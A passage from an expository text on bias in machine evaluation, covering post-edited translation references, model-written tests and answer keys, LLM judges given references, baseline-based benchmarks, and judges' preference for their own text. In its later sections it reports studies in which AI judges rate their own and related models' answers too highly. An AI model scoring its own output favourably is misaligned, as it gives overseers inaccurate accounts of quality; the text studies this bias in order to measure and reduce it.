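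Popović and colleagues recommend using post-edits of a good system as references and avoiding those of a poor one. In this data, the advice works largely because the bias then favours the better systems, but evaluators who already knew which systems were better would have little need for the test. Pooling all four post-edits is more informative. Every candidate then has its own corrected draft among the references, so all of them get the advantage, and the resulting order matches the human ranking.

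This bias has affected an official competition. The organisers of WMT 2020 forbade post-editing, but the agency that supplied the English–Czech reference post-edited output from Online-B, a commercial system that was itself being evaluated. Kloudová, Bojar and Popel (2021) uncovered this in *Detecting Post-edited References and Their Effect on Human Evaluation*, and the agency acknowledged it. Against the official reference, Online-B scored 41.1 BLEU and the system that people rated best scored 35.9. Against two independent references, Online-B scored lower than that system, with 31.1 to its 36.5 on one and 26.4 to its 30.2 on the other.

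The post-edited reference was a good translation, but it kept some of the draft's mistakes. Raters who compared it with the English source gave it 85.6 out of 100, ahead of the best system at 82.8 and Online-B, which produced the draft, at 70.5. Online-B had misspelled the company name "Endeavor" as "Endeavour", and the post-editor left it. The draft and the reference also both used a Czech word for commissioned officers where the source described police officers.

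To find the post-edited documents, Kloudová and colleagues scored Online-B and the best system on each document against the official reference, then subtracted the best system's score from Online-B's. Online-B scored higher on 104 of the 130 documents, although it was a much weaker system.

### When the draft is out of date

Corrected drafts can also be reused after the system that produced them has been replaced. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) wanted to improve a newer model, GPT-OSS 120B, using English–Hindi post-edits of an older system's output. Of 24,220 post-edits, 55.3% were closer to the old system's output, 23.7% were closer to the newer model's, and the rest were equally close to both. Post-edits are probably closer to the old system's output than this in general, because the researchers had selected ones that changed the draft's style or punctuation.

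They trained the newer model in several ways and scored the results on 5,000 test segments, again with post-edits as references. As a separate measure of quality, a judge from another model family, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked each translation for seven kinds of fault, including mistranslation, wrong terminology and poor style. The last column below gives the change in the share of translations that passed all seven checks. (chrF counts shared runs of characters, and COMET is the trained metric from the previous section.)

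| Version of the newer model | BLEU | chrF | COMET | Passing all checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.4 | 55.6 | 83.6 | – |
| Trained to imitate the post-edits | 45.8 | 59.7 | 83.7 | +1.8 points |
| Partial version of StalePO | 41.0 | 52.3 | 83.1 | +7.4 points |
| StalePO | 36.4 | 52.2 | 82.9 | +14.9 points |

The version that improved most scored lowest on all three metrics. Professional translators checked 2,000 segments and found a similar improvement for StalePO, 13.8 points, although accuracy fell by 3.5 points. Part of the conflict came from vocabulary. The company's style guide specified everyday loanwords, such as the English "enter" in Hindi script, but the post-edits kept the formal Hindi word. A translation that followed the guide therefore lost points.

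The reversal isn't complete, since the partial version gained on both BLEU and quality. StalePO also trains the model to make both the old draft and its correction less likely, so some loss of resemblance was built into the method. The experiment shows that a score against post-edits can fall while quality rises, but not how often this would happen with systems improved in other ways.

Lightly edited references can also favor the drafts they came from. *INDICQE-APE* (Kanojia, Sindhujan et al., 2026) asked three models to improve machine translations from English into four Indian languages, then scored both the results and the unedited drafts against human post-edits of the same drafts. In Marathi, Tamil and Malayalam, the unedited draft beat all three models. Human editors had left 12% to 31% of the segments in these languages untouched, and on those segments the draft gets a perfect score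 while any other correct translation loses points. In Hindi, where editors had left only 0.5% untouched, two of the three models beat the draft.

CometKiwi, a trained metric that uses the source and no reference, gave nearly the opposite result. It rated the models above the unedited draft in 11 of 12 comparisons. In all four languages, it gave the top rank to a model that ignored the draft and translated from the source. Scoring against the post-edit references put that model last in three of the four. Nobody rated these outputs by hand, so the disagreement doesn't show which ranking is right. *REBEAL* notes that reference-free methods have not consistently outperformed reference-based ones.

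Post-edits are still the right references for measuring how much editing a system's output needs, which a translation company may want to know. Scarton (2019), in *Estimating post-editing effort*, found that comparing a draft with its own correction was the best way to track the work of correcting it. The comparison becomes biased when evaluators read the score as quality and use it to compare the drafting system with others.

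### Uncorrected output as a reference

Some researchers have used machine translations as references without human correction. Albrecht and Hwa (2007) called these pseudo-references in *Regression for Sentence-Level MT Evaluation with Pseudo References*. They reserved four of ten Chinese–English systems to supply references and scored sentences from the other six, so no system was scored against its own output.

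BLEU's correlation with human ratings of individual sentences was 0.54 with one human reference and 0.61 with four machine references, almost as high as with four human references (0.63). The correlation depended heavily on the quality of the reference system, ranging from 0.37 with the worst system alone to 0.58 with the best.

Albrecht and Hwa use an analogy to explain why flawed references can be useful. A point on a line can be located by its distance from one end, or by its distances from two points in the middle. One middle point isn't enough, because the point being located could lie on either side of it. Similarly, comparing a translation with several imperfect ones can help to locate its quality, if we know how good each of them is. They therefore trained a scorer on human ratings to learn how much weight to give to resemblance to each reference system. If resembling a system's output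 usually went with a low rating, the scorer learned to lower a translation's score for that resemblance. With four machine references, this raised the correlation to 0.63.

Some of the success came from the wide range of quality among the six candidates. When the researchers looked at sentences from one system at a time, BLEU did better with four human references than with four machine ones for three of the four systems they examined. For the best system, the correlation was 0.47 with human references and 0.39 with machine ones.

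A year later, Albrecht and Hwa (2008), in *The Role of Pseudo References in MT Evaluation*, repeated the test on translations from German, Spanish and French. Replacing one human reference with the output of three systems raised BLEU's correlation with human judgments on five of six test sets. On the sixth, Spanish news, it fell from 0.33 to 0.32. On the German texts, their trained scorer did no better than BLEU with one human reference.

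One of the three reference systems, Systran, was also a candidate this time. Albrecht and Hwa argue that Systran wouldn't automatically score high, because their scorer also compares each candidate with the other two references and weights each reference by its past reliability. That argument doesn't apply to plain BLEU, which gives the maximum score to any sentence that matches a reference exactly.

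They suggest that pseudo-references helped because two good systems seldom make the same wrong word choice, so words that match are usually correct. This was plausible for three systems that took quite different approaches. It is less likely to hold for current language models, which learn from much of the same text and sometimes from each other's output.

Machine references did worse in a test with newer systems. In *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References*, Vamvas, Domhan and colleagues (2023) used as references output from the 2021 WMT competition in which annotators had found no errors. When they compared two systems, they took the references from other systems, so neither was scored against its own output. Even so, the share of system pairs that BLEU ranked as people did fell from 74% with human references to 65% with machine ones, and for chrF it fell from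 74% to 61%.

A style that the systems share is a likely cause of this drop, which neither errors nor a candidate matching its own text can explain. The machine references tended to be more literal than the human ones. One translated "even in fresh air" word for word as "auch an der frischen Luft", while the human translator wrote "auch im Freien" (even outdoors). Literal candidates from any system score higher against references like these.

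COMET, which is trained on human ratings, barely changed (69.3% to 68.5%). Vamvas and colleagues tested whether this training was the reason by further training Prism, the paraphrase-based metric from the previous section, on human ratings. Its loss from machine references shrank from 13 percentage points to 9. There were few system pairs, and the results varied by language, with BLEU losing nothing on Chinese–English. Training on human ratings seems to reduce the bias without removing it, and in the StalePO experiment COMET still gave the best version the lowest score.

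### Tests that a model writes and marks

The same model can write the questions and the references, and then grade the answers. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) separated the effects of these roles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts per language pair for translation, with a reference for each, and all three models translated every text. The scoring did not use the references, so the bias could enter only through the choice of texts and the scorer.

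For each text, the researchers ranked the three translations from 1 (best) to 3. They defined a model's self-bias as the average rank it receives when it supplies the test, minus the average rank it receives when the other two do:

self-bias(i) = rank(i, set by i) − average of rank(i, set by j) over the other models j

The table gives averages for translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. A value of −0.3 means the model ranks itself 0.3 places higher than its peers rank it. The researchers isolated the effect of the texts by having an independent metric, MetricX-QE, do the scoring, and the effect of the scorer by having the models grade translations of texts that people had written.

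| What the model supplied | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The texts | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| The scores | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

When the models supplied both the texts and the scores, each ranked itself first, so at least two of the rankings are wrong. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, since supplying both always produced more self-bias than supplying the texts alone. But for Gemini and GPT-4.1, supplying both produced less self-bias than supplying the scores alone. This suggests that scoring contributes more than writing, though the comparison is loose because the scores-only condition used different texts.

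The models wrote different texts when they also had to supply a reference for each one. When Gemini had to add an English translation, MetricX-QE's error score for translations of its Bemba texts fell from 8.5 to 2.7. The score for Claude's texts fell only from 4.1 to 3.9. Xu and colleagues infer that a model avoids sentences it can't translate well.

Removing the references didn't remove the self-bias. On Bemba texts that the models wrote without references, it went from −0.59 to −0.52 for Gemini, from −0.20 to −0.25 for GPT-4.1 and from −0.62 to −0.76 for Claude. The remaining bias comes from the scorer and from each model's way of writing.

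Self-bias was strongest when the models wrote in languages with little training data. In Bemba or Aymara, each model reused its own narrow set of phrases. At least ten four-word runs were repeats in 22% of Gemini's texts and in none of Claude's. Gemini was also somewhat better than the others at translating its own repetitive texts into clean English. When the models wrote in English for translation into Bemba, their vocabularies were similarly varied and the self-bias nearly vanished (−0.15, 0.10 and 0.14). Keeping only the 50 texts least similar to the rest of a model's writing reduced the bias from the texts for all three models.

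Low self-bias in a widely used language can also mean that the test is too easy. On Chinese–English translation, almost every average score was above 5.5 out of 6, so favouritism could not raise scores much.

Xu and colleagues also had the models write and grade open-ended prompts in the style of Chatbot Arena, which is closer to alignment evaluation. On English prompts, Gemini and Claude showed about zero self-bias, while GPT-4.1 favoured itself by 0.21 of a rank. Part of this was general leniency, since GPT-4.1 also placed both rivals about 0.1 of a rank higher than the other tests did. On Bemba prompts, all three models favoured themselves, by 0.18 to 0.39.

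The three models agreed much more about models outside their group. On Bemba, they all ranked three open-weight models in the same order: Gemma 3, Mistral Large, Qwen3. The gaps between these models were large, so the agreement is weak evidence that a model-written test can distinguish models that perform similarly.

### Editing without a source text

Model-drafted references for alignment scoring carry the same risk, but open-ended advice often has nothing like a translation's source text to check the reference against. The raters at WMT 2020 could compare every translation with the English text, so the faulty reference didn't mislead them. A post-editor can also use the source to find what a draft translation gets wrong or leaves out.

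Someone who edits a model's advice usually has only the user's question and the draft. In the earlier example of falsified safety records, suppose the draft recommends telling a manager. An editor may improve its tone and approve the rest, because nothing in the question indicates that the draft leaves out the regulator. The same editor might also approve another model's draft that recommends telling the regulator. Both references then look independent of the models because a human approved them, although the advice came from the models. Where a question has a checkable answer, such as the safe dose of a medicine, the editor can use outside evidence as the source.

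Pooling every candidate's corrected draft is also a weaker remedy when there is no source. In the test by Popović and colleagues, adding a system's own corrected draft to the other three raised the worst system's BLEU score by 8 points and the best system's by 14, so pooling didn't hide the difference in quality. But if an editor of advice approves most drafts with few changes, every candidate matches its own reference almost perfectly and the scores no longer separate good advice from bad.

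The method that exposed the Czech reference does carry over, because it needs no source text. Evaluators can check whether a reference is suspiciously closer to one model's answers than to those of another model that is at least as good. This can reveal borrowed wording, but it will find little if an editor rewrites the draft thoroughly while keeping its recommendation.

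## Judges that are given a model-written reference

A judge reads the reference instead of counting shared words, so it can give credit to a correct answer that is worded differently. It can also mark a good answer wrong because the reference contains a mistake. How often each happens depends largely on whether anyone has checked the reference and whether the judge could have answered the question itself.

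### From the prompt to the verdict

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) adapts its prompts from MT-Bench. The prompt for grading a single answer opens with instructions to compare the answer with the reference, identify and explain any mistakes, and finish with a verdict of correct or incorrect. The question, the reference and the candidate's answer follow, each under its own label. In the pairwise version, two answers follow the reference and the judge names the more correct one. Judges sometimes favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers ran every pair in both orders and counted a tie if the verdict changed.

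The instructions also tell the judge that "the reference answer is always correct". Evaluators can only promise this if someone has checked the references. MT-Bench supplies references by GPT-4, a 2023 model, for its 40 maths and reasoning questions. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed them and found that 15 had a wrong final answer or invalid reasoning.

### Questions the judge cannot answer

To measure what a reference contributes, the same researchers had finance professionals write 160 business and finance questions with full answers, which took about an hour per question. They added the 40 MT-Bench questions with corrected references. Six models from 2024 answered all 200 questions, and human experts labelled each of the 1,200 responses three times as correct, incorrect or unsure. After dropping the 14% of responses without a clear consensus, the researchers built 604 pairs, each with one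 correct and one incorrect answer. Five of the six models also served as judges.

GPT-4o's agreement with the experts on these pairs, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.47 with no reference, 0.64 when GPT-4o first wrote its own reference, and 0.85 with a human one. So a self-written reference seems to give almost half the benefit of a human one, averaged over all the questions. But the benefit differed between the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly as a candidate and those it had got wrong. The table gives the kappas for all five judges.

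| Judge | Judge was right, own reference | Judge was wrong, no reference | Judge was wrong, own reference | Judge was wrong, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Phi-4 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

With its own reference, GPT-4o's kappa falls from 0.78 on questions it can answer to 0.14 on questions it can't. (The paper's April 2026 revision gives 0.86 and 0.16.) On the questions they got wrong, all five judges agreed less with the experts when given their own reference than when given none. Each judge's drop is small compared with its margin of error, but all five go the same way, because a judge that has written down a wrong answer, under a heading that calls it correct, will grade right answers against it.

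A good reference made more difference than a good judge. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, reached an overall kappa of 0.56 with human references, ahead of GPT-4o without references. But having a model read the reference still worked better than measuring text overlap with it. Choosing the answer closer to the same human references gave a kappa of 0.02 with BLEU and 0.26 with ROUGE, while the weakest judge reached 0.50.

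We can work out how much a faulty reference distorts a candidate's score. Suppose each question has one right answer, the judge follows the reference completely, and the reference is wrong on a share e of the questions. On those questions, the candidate is right with frequency a and repeats the reference's mistake with frequency s. It loses credit for the right answers and gains credit for the repeated mistakes:

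score − true accuracy = e × (s − a)

GPT-4o answered 68.1% of the finance questions correctly, so if it wrote the references, e would be about 0.32. A close relative that repeated 80% of GPT-4o's mistakes and correctly answered 10% of the questions GPT-4o got wrong would score 22 points too high. An unrelated model that repeated 10% of the mistakes and correctly answered half of those questions would score 13 points too low. The rates for these two models are invented, but they show how a moderately unreliable reference writer can reorder a ranking when related models share its mistakes.

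Removing the reference can also make a judge unreliable. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to accept incorrect answers when they had no reference. In the experimental setting with the largest effect, adding a reference reversed 85% of the verdicts. The changes generally agreed with a sample of human ratings. They recommend that evaluators test a judge with references on a sample of the task before relying on it without them. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) reports a similar failure on questions about solar cells. Two open-weight judges, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones without the answer key.

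### Checked references and self-preference

Krumdick and colleagues tested whether the reference has to come from a person. They took the questions that the experts said GPT-4o had answered correctly and gave its answers to the judges as references. They compared these with human references, no reference, references from unrelated questions, and human references they had edited to contain an error.

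| Reference | Kappa with the experts |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and checked by experts | 0.61 |
| From an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

The checked GPT-4o references scored slightly lower than the human references, but the difference was not statistically significant. With margins of about 0.07 on each figure, the experiment can't rule out a modest real difference. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that correctness matters more than authorship, and that checking a model's answers can replace writing new ones. A subtly wrong reference was clearly worse than an irrelevant one.

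They also measured self-preference by comparing how often a judge accepted incorrect answers of its own with how often it accepted those of other models. On average, judges were more lenient towards their own answers with every kind of reference. The gap was especially large when the judge had no reference or had written its own, and they warn that self-written references make self-preference worse than having none. Human references reduced both the errors and the gap.

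The same self-written reference that raised GPT-4o's overall kappa from 0.47 to 0.64 also made judges' self-preference worse. GPT-4o could answer most of the questions, and on those the reference helped it judge every model's answers. On the rest, its own answer often contains the same mistake as its reference, and it accepts the answer because the two match. An evaluator who looked only at average agreement with people would see an improvement and miss the bias.

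*Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), an earlier study of free-form question answering, found no significant self-preference when judges had reference answers, and attributed this to the references. However, the judges were older models, and the study reports no comparison without references. Its finding is consistent with the finance results if the references were independent of the judges. It does not show that self-preference would be absent if the judge or a related model wrote the references.

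### The case for model-written references

For open-ended requests, which unlike factual questions have no answer that an expert can verify, the best evidence for model-written references comes from Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*. They tested 11 open-weight judges on 1,385 pairs of answers from five datasets in which people had already chosen the better answer. The datasets cover following instructions, multi-turn conversation and summarising as instructed. GPT-4o wrote nearly all the references, and both it and the judges date from 2024.

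Judges picked the same answer as people 73.7% of the time without references and 79.1% of the time with GPT-4o's references. Much of the gain came from the prompt. With an older prompt that gave little guidance on how to use the reference, agreement was only 74.0% when GPT-4o wrote the reference and 73.3% when the judge wrote its own. In their new prompt, RefEval, the researchers instruct the judge to check facts against the reference, work out what makes the reference a good response, and compare how closely each answer matches it.

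Weak judges gained the most. Mistral 7B rose from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama 3.1 70B rose from 85.6% to 85.9% and Qwen 2.5 14B fell from 83.3% to 82.4%. GPT-4o, judging with its own references, rose from 86.8% to 87.6%. These results agree with the finance experiment. A reference helps when it contains something the judge wouldn't have worked out, which is rarely true of a judge's own answer.

References from weaker models still helped a little. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, accuracy on four of the datasets was 83.2% with no reference, 83.4% with one from the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2 and 85.0% with one from the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo. GPT-4o's references gave 85.6%.

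The researchers also tried to help strong judges by having an expert improve the references for 23 adversarial pairs that GPT-4o had judged wrongly. The expert did not see the answers. GPT-4o's accuracy on the whole adversarial set rose from 86.8% to 88.4%, a gain of about 5 of the 319 pairs. Its accuracy could hardly have fallen, since they edited references only for pairs it had got wrong. GPT-4.1 improved by a similar amount (86.7% to 88.6%), which is somewhat better evidence because the pairs were selected for GPT-4o's errors.

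A second prompt, RefMatch, makes the judge close to a similarity metric, because its stated goal is to find which output shows "closer similarity to the reference". Accuracy was 77.7%, four points higher than without a reference and only 1.4 points lower than with RefEval. For these judges, similarity to GPT-4o's answer predicted human preference better than their own assessment of quality did.

RefMatch also has the judge ignore shared words and format if the answer doesn't do what the user asked. Judging by similarity to the reference helps a judge that is less capable than the reference writer, but it stopped helping once the judge was as capable. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 86.8% to 84.6% when it had to judge by similarity to its own answers.

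These accuracy figures don't show whether GPT-4o's relatives got undeserved wins, because Shi and colleagues didn't break the results down by the source of the competing answers. Suppose that in 100 of 1,000 pairs, a relative of GPT-4o faces a better answer from an unrelated model. The reference could cut the judge's total errors from 263 to 209, as it did on average here, while errors on those 100 pairs rise from 26 to 60. The judge would then be more accurate overall but more biased toward GPT-4o's relatives. Shi and colleagues then used reference-guided judges to train models, which could pass such a bias on to the trained models.

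### Do judges agree because they are right?

References also made the 11 judges agree with each other more often, on 81.4% of pairs instead of 76.6%. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the "shared grounding" of a reference. Two judges can agree more because each gets more verdicts right, or because both rely on the same text and copy its mistakes. If a reference recommends the worse course of action and every judge follows it, agreement reaches 100% and all the verdicts are wrong.

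With human labels for every pair, we can separate these two explanations. There are only two answers to choose from, so two judges disagree exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right. If e is the average error rate and b is how often both judges are wrong:

disagreement = 2 × (e − b)

Without references, the judges' error rate e is 0.263 and their disagreement rate is 0.234, so the rate b at which two judges make the same error is 0.146. When one judge errs, another therefore makes the same error about 55% of the time (0.146 / 0.263). With references, e is 0.209 and disagreement is 0.186, so b is 0.116 and the share is again about 55%. Because the judges made fewer errors but their errors were no more alike, greater accuracy accounts, on average, for the whole increase in agreement.

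In the same calculation for the MT-Bench conversations, the share of errors that two judges have in common rises from 58% to 62%, which may be a small anchoring effect. But for the adversarial pairs, the share falls from 62% to 55%.

This supports using model-written references on tasks like these, but the tasks lean towards questions where people agree. The researchers kept only summarisation pairs on which all annotators had agreed, and left out brainstorming and open questions from another dataset, partly because these are more subjective. Anchoring should be stronger where the judge has less other information to rely on. Most alignment evaluations also have no human labels, so b is unknown and high agreement between judges could mean either thing.

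### When the reference contradicts the judge

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging Against the Reference* that many judges don't follow the reference they are given, contrary to what we have assumed so far. They took questions from four factual datasets and swapped the reference for a different answer, either a random answer of the same type or a plausible alternative. Thirteen judges then graded answers that matched the original reference and answers that matched the swapped one. Their task was to grade by the reference they had, so an answer that matched the swapped reference counted as correct.

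On science questions with random swaps, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Half of the answers matched the swapped reference, so a judge that marked every answer wrong would score 50%. Accuracy fell most on answers that matched the swapped reference, which suggests that GPT-4o mostly marked them wrong. Larger models did not reliably follow the swapped reference better than smaller ones, but models that reason before answering did much better. On the same questions, Qwen3 30B fell to 49.3%, while its reasoning version fell only to 85.2%. GPT-5, the newest judge in the test, lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset.

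The drop in accuracy appears to come from the judge's prior knowledge. Accuracy fell further when the swapped answer was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and further on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly. Prompting only partly helped. A blunter instruction to follow the reference cut GPT-4o's accuracy loss on one dataset from 37 points to 23. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the loss for plausible swaps but increased it for random ones on three of the four datasets, apparently because the reasoning gave it more chances to draw on prior knowledge.

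Ignoring the reference could be an advantage in a judge when the reference is model-written and may be wrong, although Lee and colleagues treat it as a fault. Krumdick and colleagues describe a case in which the reference had swapped the definitions of annuities and individual retirement accounts. GPT-4o identified the swap and accepted a correct answer, although its instructions said the reference is always correct. They saw this several times, but only with GPT-4o, and most of the judges' departures from wrong references were simple errors.

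This safeguard fails where the circularity is worst. Lee and colleagues also ran a version in which the swapped reference was the judge's own wrong answer, and the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. A judge overrides a reference when it contradicts the judge's own answer, so it is most likely to correct a model whose mistakes differ from its own. It is unlikely to override its own mistakes, or those of a related model that gives the same wrong answers.

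*Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The judges checked the values that an AI agent passes to a software tool, such as the ID of a rental car. When the researchers changed the correct value in the reference to a wrong one, and nothing else, the judges' acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 points on two benchmarks, and their acceptance of wrong values rose by 20 to 58 points.

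The two findings are compatible because a judge has a strong prior about a chemistry fact but none about whether a car's ID is 657356933, so it follows the reference on the ID. On a third benchmark, the researchers created the wrong values by rule, and the judges rejected almost all of them when they had no reference. A misleading reference raised acceptance of these values by at most 20 points.

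Advice probably falls somewhere in between. In the example of the falsified safety records, a judge will likely resist a reference that recommends ignoring the problem. But a reference that only recommends telling the manager doesn't contradict the judge's knowledge, so the judge will probably accept it as the standard. Judges are therefore less likely to catch a reference that is incomplete or has a debatable emphasis than one that is outrageous.

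In the tool-call experiments, judges that wrote their own reference from the same limited input gained at most 3 points on AUROC, the chance that a judge scores a random correct value above a random wrong one. References written by a separate model that read the agent's full history improved the judges by up to 22 points. On two of the three benchmarks, these references helped more when the model writing them couldn't see the value under test. When it could see the value, it named the wrong value as the expected one up to six times as often. A reference writer that sees the candidate's answer can end up endorsing it, which is another kind of circularity.

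### One right answer or many

A reference can remove some of a judge's biases. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested fast scoring models, which return a decision without writing any reasoning. In pairwise comparisons, one of them lost 26.0 points of accuracy when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one. When it instead checked each answer against a reference, the loss disappeared (accuracy rose by 1.9 points). Another model's loss fell from 12.9 points to 0.1. Presentation has little influence when the judge only has to decide whether the final answer matches the reference.

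Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found that references helped judges on questions with a single answer to match but hurt them on news summaries, where many summaries are acceptable. Showing the judge the original article made it much better at flagging only real errors, but adding a correct reference summary next to the article removed 82% of that gain. With only the reference summary, the judge did no better than with neither (0.552 against 0.565 on a scale where 0.5 is chance). It was probably treating differences from the reference as errors.

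Even for factual questions, references are more reliable for accepting answers than for rejecting them. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), reference-based judging of 624 answers wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. For 26 answers that human annotators considered correct but that had been labeled incorrect based on the references, judges with only the references gave average scores between 0.29 and 0.34, while judges with independently retrieved facts gave averages between 0.65 and 0.78.

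This asymmetry is a serious problem for advice, because a reference answer to an open-ended question is always incomplete. The judge's prompt can make the problem worse. The RefEval and RefMatch prompts both instruct the judge to discourage content "beyond what is present in the Reference Output". That is sensible when the user wants a short factual reply, but if the reference on falsified records mentions only the manager, a candidate that also mentions the regulator loses points for the addition instead of just getting no credit for it.

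### The reference as an opponent

AlpacaEval avoids this particular problem by using the model-written text as an opponent instead of an answer key. The judge picks between the candidate's answer and one that the baseline model wrote in advance. Nothing in this design says that the baseline is correct, so a candidate can win by adding what the baseline left out. The candidate's score is its win rate, the average over n prompts of the probability that the judge prefers its answer:

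win rate(c, b) = (1/n) Σᵢ P(judge prefers c to b on prompt i)

As Shi and colleagues describe the current set-up, the baseline answers in AlpacaEval come from GPT-4, and so do those in Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark with more coding and maths. AlpacaEval's default judge is also a version of GPT-4, from November 2023. This brings back a kinship effect by another route. Suppose the judge's preference depends on the difference in quality between the two answers, plus a bonus k for text in GPT-4's style:

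P(judge prefers c to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = quality(c) − quality(b) + k(c) − k(b)

If the candidate also writes like GPT-4, the two bonuses cancel, but otherwise only the baseline gets one. With k = 0.5, a candidate exactly as good as the baseline wins 50% of the time if it writes like GPT-4 and 38% if it doesn't. The benchmark therefore ranks the GPT-4-like candidate above an equally good one that writes differently.

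A baseline can distort a ranking even when the judge has no such bias. AlpacaEval never compares two candidates directly. It ranks A above B if A beats the baseline more often. This is valid if every model has a single level of quality and the judge's preferences follow it, because a better model then has a higher win rate against any opponent. It can fail if the judge's preferences are non-transitive, meaning that the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

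Suppose A beats B on 60% of prompts, B beats C on 60%, and C beats A on 60%. Whichever model is the baseline, ranking the other two by their win rates against it contradicts the direct comparison between them.

| Baseline | Win rates against it | Resulting order | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C 60%, B 40% | C above B | B beats C |
| B | A 60%, C 40% | A above C | C beats A |
| C | B 60%, A 40% | B above A | A beats B |

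A judge's preferences can form a circle on a single prompt if the judge attends to different qualities in different pairs. It might prefer answer A to B because A is more direct, B to C because B is more thorough, and C to A because C includes a warning that A left out. Alignment evaluations are prone to this because directness, thoroughness and caution all count and nobody has fixed their relative weight.

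A judge's overall preferences can form a cycle even when its ranking on each prompt is consistent. If it ranks three models A-B-C on one prompt, B-C-A on a second and C-A-B on a third, then A beats B on two of the three prompts, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. People voting on the same answers could produce the same cycle, which political theorists call the Condorcet paradox. A more careful judge therefore can't fully solve the problem, although comparing every pair of models directly would at least reveal it.

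Judges add inconsistency of their own. *To Jev or Not to Jev* reports that, on difficult comparisons from JudgeBench, swapping the order of the two answers changed the verdict 29.3% of the time for a Claude Haiku model and 9.7% for GPT-5.6 without reasoning, but only 1.4% to 2.6% for judges that reason first. A verdict that depends on the order can't come from a single scale of quality. Running both orders cancels the effect of position, which is nearly absent in current reasoning models. But verdicts that hold in both orders can still form a circle, where model A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

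An old baseline also makes it harder to distinguish between the best models. In the formula above, an advantage of 0.5 in quality raises a candidate's win rate from 50% to 62%, but from 95% to only 97%. Shi and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024, won 94.9% of its comparisons on Arena-Hard. When win rates are this high, a small bias towards one model's style can outweigh a real difference in quality. Using a stronger model as the baseline spreads the win rates out again, but it can also change the order of the candidates.

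## Judges' preference for their own and related models' text

Without a reference, a judge relies on its own standard of a good answer, so it may score its own text and text from related models too high.

Researchers have proposed that a judge prefers its own text because it recognises it, because it favours familiar text, or because its own text is better. Recognition would benefit only the judge's own text, while familiarity would also benefit text from related models that write in a similar way. If the judge's text is better, the preference does not need correcting.

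### Recognition and familiarity

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether models recognise and prefer their own news summaries. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised 2,000 articles that already had human summaries. Each model then compared its own summaries with others in pairs, answering in separate prompts which one it had written and which was better. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. After training on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so more than 90% of the time. Across the trained models, the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

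This correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. The training also made the models more confident in their pairwise choices, which could have changed both measures. Models trained to compare the summaries' length, vowel count or readability showed the same linear relationship between the two measures.

False labels are a more direct test. When the researchers labelled each summary with the other summary's author, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the one labelled as their own on one of the two news datasets. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on the other dataset, or for Llama 2 on either dataset.

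No people rated the summaries, so some of the judges' preference for their own may have been deserved, but not all of it could have been. Suppose judge A gives its own summaries a 70% chance of being better than B's, and B gives its own a 60% chance of being better than A's. These chances add up to 130%, when they should total no more than 100%, so at least one judge is overrating its own summaries. The researchers found totals above 100% for the pairs of models they tested.

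Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose familiarity instead, and measure it by perplexity. Perplexity expresses how surprising a language model finds a text. For an answer y to a prompt x:

perplexity(y | x) = exp( −H(y | x) )

Here H is the average log-probability per token, as in the Prism metric. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, the same as for a random choice among four equally likely tokens. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because generation favors tokens to which the model gives high probability.

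Wataoka and colleagues first measured self-preference in eight models, using conversations and user votes from Chatbot Arena. They looked at pairs that included the judge's own answer and compared how often the judge agreed with the two kinds of vote:

bias = P(judge picks its own answer | user did) − P(judge picks the other answer | user did)

GPT-4 agreed with 94.5% of users' votes for its own answers but only 42.5% of their votes against them. The difference between the two rates gives a bias of 0.52. In one pair, the user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 listed some, while GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings. The user preferred GPT-3.5's list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer.

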